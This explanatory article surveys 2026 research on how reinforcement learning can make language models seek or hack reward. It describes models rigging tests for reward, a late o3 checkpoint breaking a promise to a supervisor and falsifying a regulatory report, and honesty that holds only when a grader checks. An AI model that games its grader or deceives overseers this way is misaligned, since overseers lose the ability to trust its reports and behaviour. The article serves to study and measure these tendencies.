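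The calculation assumes that the separate skills have nothing in common, but two programming tasks share a great deal. It also assumes that the shared strategy works equally well in every environment and that updates from different environments never conflict. It counts updates rather than reward. If a skill takes only ten updates to master, spreading training across more environments does no harm as long as the skill still gets those ten. The calculation also applies to any shared strategy, such as reading the instructions carefully, not just reward-seeking.

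### Seeking reward and hacking it

Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, warns against confusing reward-seeking with reward-hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of each without the other. An agent in a well-known boat game hacked its reward by spinning in circles, but it was not seeking reward because it had no concept of a grader. A language model would be seeking reward without hacking it if it saw that it could rig the tests for its code, but wrote honest code because it reasoned that a grader would probably notice.

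The second model behaves well as long as it predicts that grading will be competent. Unlike the agents that ran past the coin, it would earn high reward on levels where the right and wrong goals require different actions. Varied training may therefore remove one kind of goal misgeneralisation while favouring another.

### The Physics of RL model

A network could also earn high reward on every task without any concept of reward. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that in the extreme case the network could memorise a lookup table of good actions for each training environment. The post uses a small mathematical model to examine when training favours reward-seeking instead.

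The model sorts each attempt at a task into one of two kinds. With probability $p$ the attempt involves reasoning about reward, and its average reward is then $s$, the reward-seeking skill. Otherwise the average reward is $l$, the local skill, which comes from habits specific to that environment. The expected reward is

$$R = ps + (1-p)l.$$

Training adjusts the log-odds of each of these three numbers. For $p$, the log-odds are $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and following the gradient of the reward changes them at the rate

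$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(s-l).$$

Reward-seeking becomes more common when it earns more than the local habits do, but this happens slowly if it is rare, because training seldom samples it. The model improves at each strategy in proportion to how often it uses that strategy, and either can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail if it starts with an advantage and the model improves slowly at the local habits, or if the two start level and the model improves very fast at reward-seeking.

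With several environments, an update in environment $i$ also affects environment $j$, by a factor $C_{ij}$. If training divides a fixed number of updates evenly among $N$ environments, one round of small updates changes the log-odds in environment $j$ by

$$\Delta z_j = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{ij}\,p_i(1-p_i)(s_i-l_i).$$

Suppose that in each of 100 environments, reward-seeking has a probability of 1% and earns 0.3 more than the local habits. The change is about $0.003\,\eta$ in every environment with full transfer, and a hundredth of that without transfer.

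Transfer can also spread a strategy to environments where it lowers the reward. Suppose reward-seeking earns 0.3 more in 60 of 100 environments and 0.3 less in the other 40, so that its average advantage is 0.06. With full transfer, it becomes more common in all 100. In a table, it would become less common in those 40.

### How rare the strategy can be

The main result in *Physics of RL* is that the less probable reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more environments it needs to dominate by the end. The smallest number of environments at which it dominates is called the critical diversity. Plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, the critical diversity follows roughly a straight line. This relation holds when reward-seeking begins with an advantage and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer.

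A simplified version shows where such a line can come from. Let reward-seeking always earn 0.6 and transfer fully. The local skill starts at 0.2 in every environment, improves at the standard rate and does not transfer. Dividing the equation for $p$ by the one for $l$ removes time and gives

$$\frac{dp}{dl} = N\,\frac{p^2(1-p)(0.6-l)}{l^2(1-l)^2}.$$

With a small starting probability $p_0$, it takes about $0.54/p_0$ environments for reward-seeking to account for half of all attempts by the time the local skill catches up at 0.6. This estimate comes from integrating from the start to that point.

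| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 540 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,400 |

A strategy that is ten times as rare needs about ten times as many environments. This version of the model leaves out improvement in the reward-seeking skill, which helps the strategy keep its lead in the full model.

The post then drops the assumption that all environments are alike. It places up to 10,000 of them at random points in a space, makes transfer between them weaken with distance, and draws the starting values at random. Reward-seeking still rises with diversity, provided it helps on average and transfers no worse than the local skills. The absolute numbers mean little, because the simulations adjust the distances so that different kinds of space give comparable results.

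*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task directly does not improve the reward-seeking skill, although a network that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the code. One commenter objected that the model does not account for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking takes. If reward-seeking merely draws on local skill in each environment, training will do little to favour that extra step. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises across environments, so wide usefulness cannot be what defines reward-seeking. The model predicts only that variety favours strategies that transfer and help, and whether reward-seeking is one of them has to be measured.

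### What the model is like before training starts

The starting probability matters even on a single task. Barzdukas and colleagues proved, for their mixture of policies, that when two policies are equally rewarded, the one that starts out more probable increases its lead. In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published a toy model that uses the same equation but adds the randomness of real training, which estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. Two equally good actions can then start with the same probability and end with very different ones, because whichever happens to be sampled more often in the first few steps gets larger updates. Small batches and large update sizes make the outcome more variable.

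Geodesic also considered unequal rewards. Suppose an honest approach solves 80% of the tasks, earning 0.8 on average, while a hack always earns 1. If a model's attempts are initially 90% failures, 9% honest attempts and 1% hacks, its average reward is 0.082. The parameter for an honest attempt then rises at a rate of $0.09 \times (0.8 - 0.082) = 0.065$ and the parameter for the hack at $0.01 \times (1 - 0.082) = 0.009$, so the honest approach becomes common first, although it earns less.

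Honest attempts eventually lose their lead. Once the model makes 99% honest attempts and 1% hacks, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts earn slightly less than this and hacks earn much more, so hacks become more common, at first very slowly. A good starting point can therefore determine what a model learns in a run of ordinary length, but in this mathematical model, enough further training always leads to the strategy with the highest reward.

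If two motives earn equal reward, no amount of training corrects the initial balance between them. In Geodesic's last example, a model has two motives for completing a task, one aligned and one misaligned, that lead to the same behaviour in training and opposite behaviour elsewhere. Runs with different initial mixtures of the motives had identical success curves in training, but only the run in which the aligned motive started ahead behaved well in the new setting. Based on models of this kind, Puria (2026) advises developers in *Puria's Shortform* to ask whether a change to training affects a model's actions or its motivations, and to be humble about predicting the effect on motivations.

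Geodesic's model has only one task, so it leaves out task diversity. Together with the previous model, it suggests that developers could limit a shared strategy by making it rarer before reinforcement learning begins or by reducing how much it helps. Neither model shows how rare the strategy would have to be in a real system.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantitatively describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and coauthors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and tested it across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Arguments about why traits spread have mostly been verbal, and the framework is meant to provide quantities that people on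 different sides can measure.

These pressures call for different remedies. If a trait spreads because attempts that show it receive more reward, developers can change the reward. If it spreads because updates on one task strengthen it on others, correcting the reward on the task where it appears may not be enough.

The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Compute must be fixed because a run with more environments is often also longer, and in Geodesic's model length alone can change which strategy wins. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same number of updates, each on a different number of environments, and then compare how much they seek reward.

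### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Such a test must measure reward-seeking, which is difficult when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what the model believes about the grader and observe whether its behaviour changes to match.

They fine-tune two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have nothing to imitate. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of programs with double quotes from the first and second copy, the measure is the difference in log-odds,

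$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents describe a second authority's preference because, in early experiments that described only one, models treated the other authorities as sharing it. A model whose goal was to please users therefore also changed its style. If the prompt states the preferences instead, a capable model may detect the test, as GPT-5.5 did in one example, where it chose the style that users preferred.

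To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average, which the researchers attribute to weak training. That version still leaned more towards users than the original model did. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a model than for judging one alone.

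### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of four authorities and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

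On average, the checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on, whether it was paired against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The balance between the other authorities changed less. This difference is the study's best evidence, because a general improvement in absorbing documents should have affected all the pairings. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

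They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who want honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
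|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made the late checkpoint much more honest, but believing that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest, because it had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents.

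These results show that reward-seeking grew over one training run. They do not test the prediction about variety, because the checkpoints differ in how long they trained and the study did not vary the number of environments.

### A null result and some reward hackers

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project on a training course, applied the method to another model, Olmo 3, and found no such growth. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers.

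Both toy models are compatible with the null result in Olmo 3. Reward-seeking may have been too rare at the start, training may have been too short or too uniform, or reasoning about the grader may not have helped on its tasks. But because the toy models are compatible with either result, the two results together don't support them until someone measures these factors in both trained models. For now, the null result is evidence against Meinke's broader statement that models have converged on reward-seeking, at least if it is meant to cover every model trained this way.

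Training that rewards hacking has a clearer effect. Højmark and colleagues compared two models with versions that other researchers had trained to hack their rewards. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained the same two models on a varied set of coding environments that allowed hacking. Both models then hacked in new environments with a different structure, and sought reward more than before. A separate trick for each environment would not have carried over, so the models must have learned something that the environments shared. They did not, however, become egregiously misaligned.

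### Beneficial traits

Good habits can spread in the same way. If 50 of the 1,000 updates in the earlier calculation (5%) reward honesty across 12 subject areas, separate entries for each area would receive about four updates each, while a shared habit of honesty could receive all 50.

For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment in 2026 using generated conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. The conversations tested 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. In one, a blogger asks whether a medical trial that the model cited earlier is real, and a good answer plainly retracts the claim. They trained one model on a mix of 5% these conversations and 95% standard reinforcement learning data, and a baseline on standard data alone with the same compute.

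The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. When the special data came only from health conversations, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for reward-hacking in code and for deception, so overlap in subject matter cannot explain those gains.

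However, the sharing is far from complete. Across a range of OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of about 0.11, which is above chance but much lower than it would be if a single trait of good behaviour governed everything.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. Over 100 training steps of 512 responses each, GPT-OSS-20B improved on the traits in new domains and on alignment benchmarks. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

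Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking can also raise scores on alignment evaluations. A model that has learned to work out what graders want would give honest answers wherever it expected a grader to check for honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model was more resistant to prompts and fine-tuning designed to make it misbehave. This is some evidence of a more robust change, but they say the sources of the effect need further work. The contrastive documents provide a more direct check. If a model trained on beneficial traits stayed honest after learning that its grader preferred completed tasks, reward-seeking could not explain its honesty.
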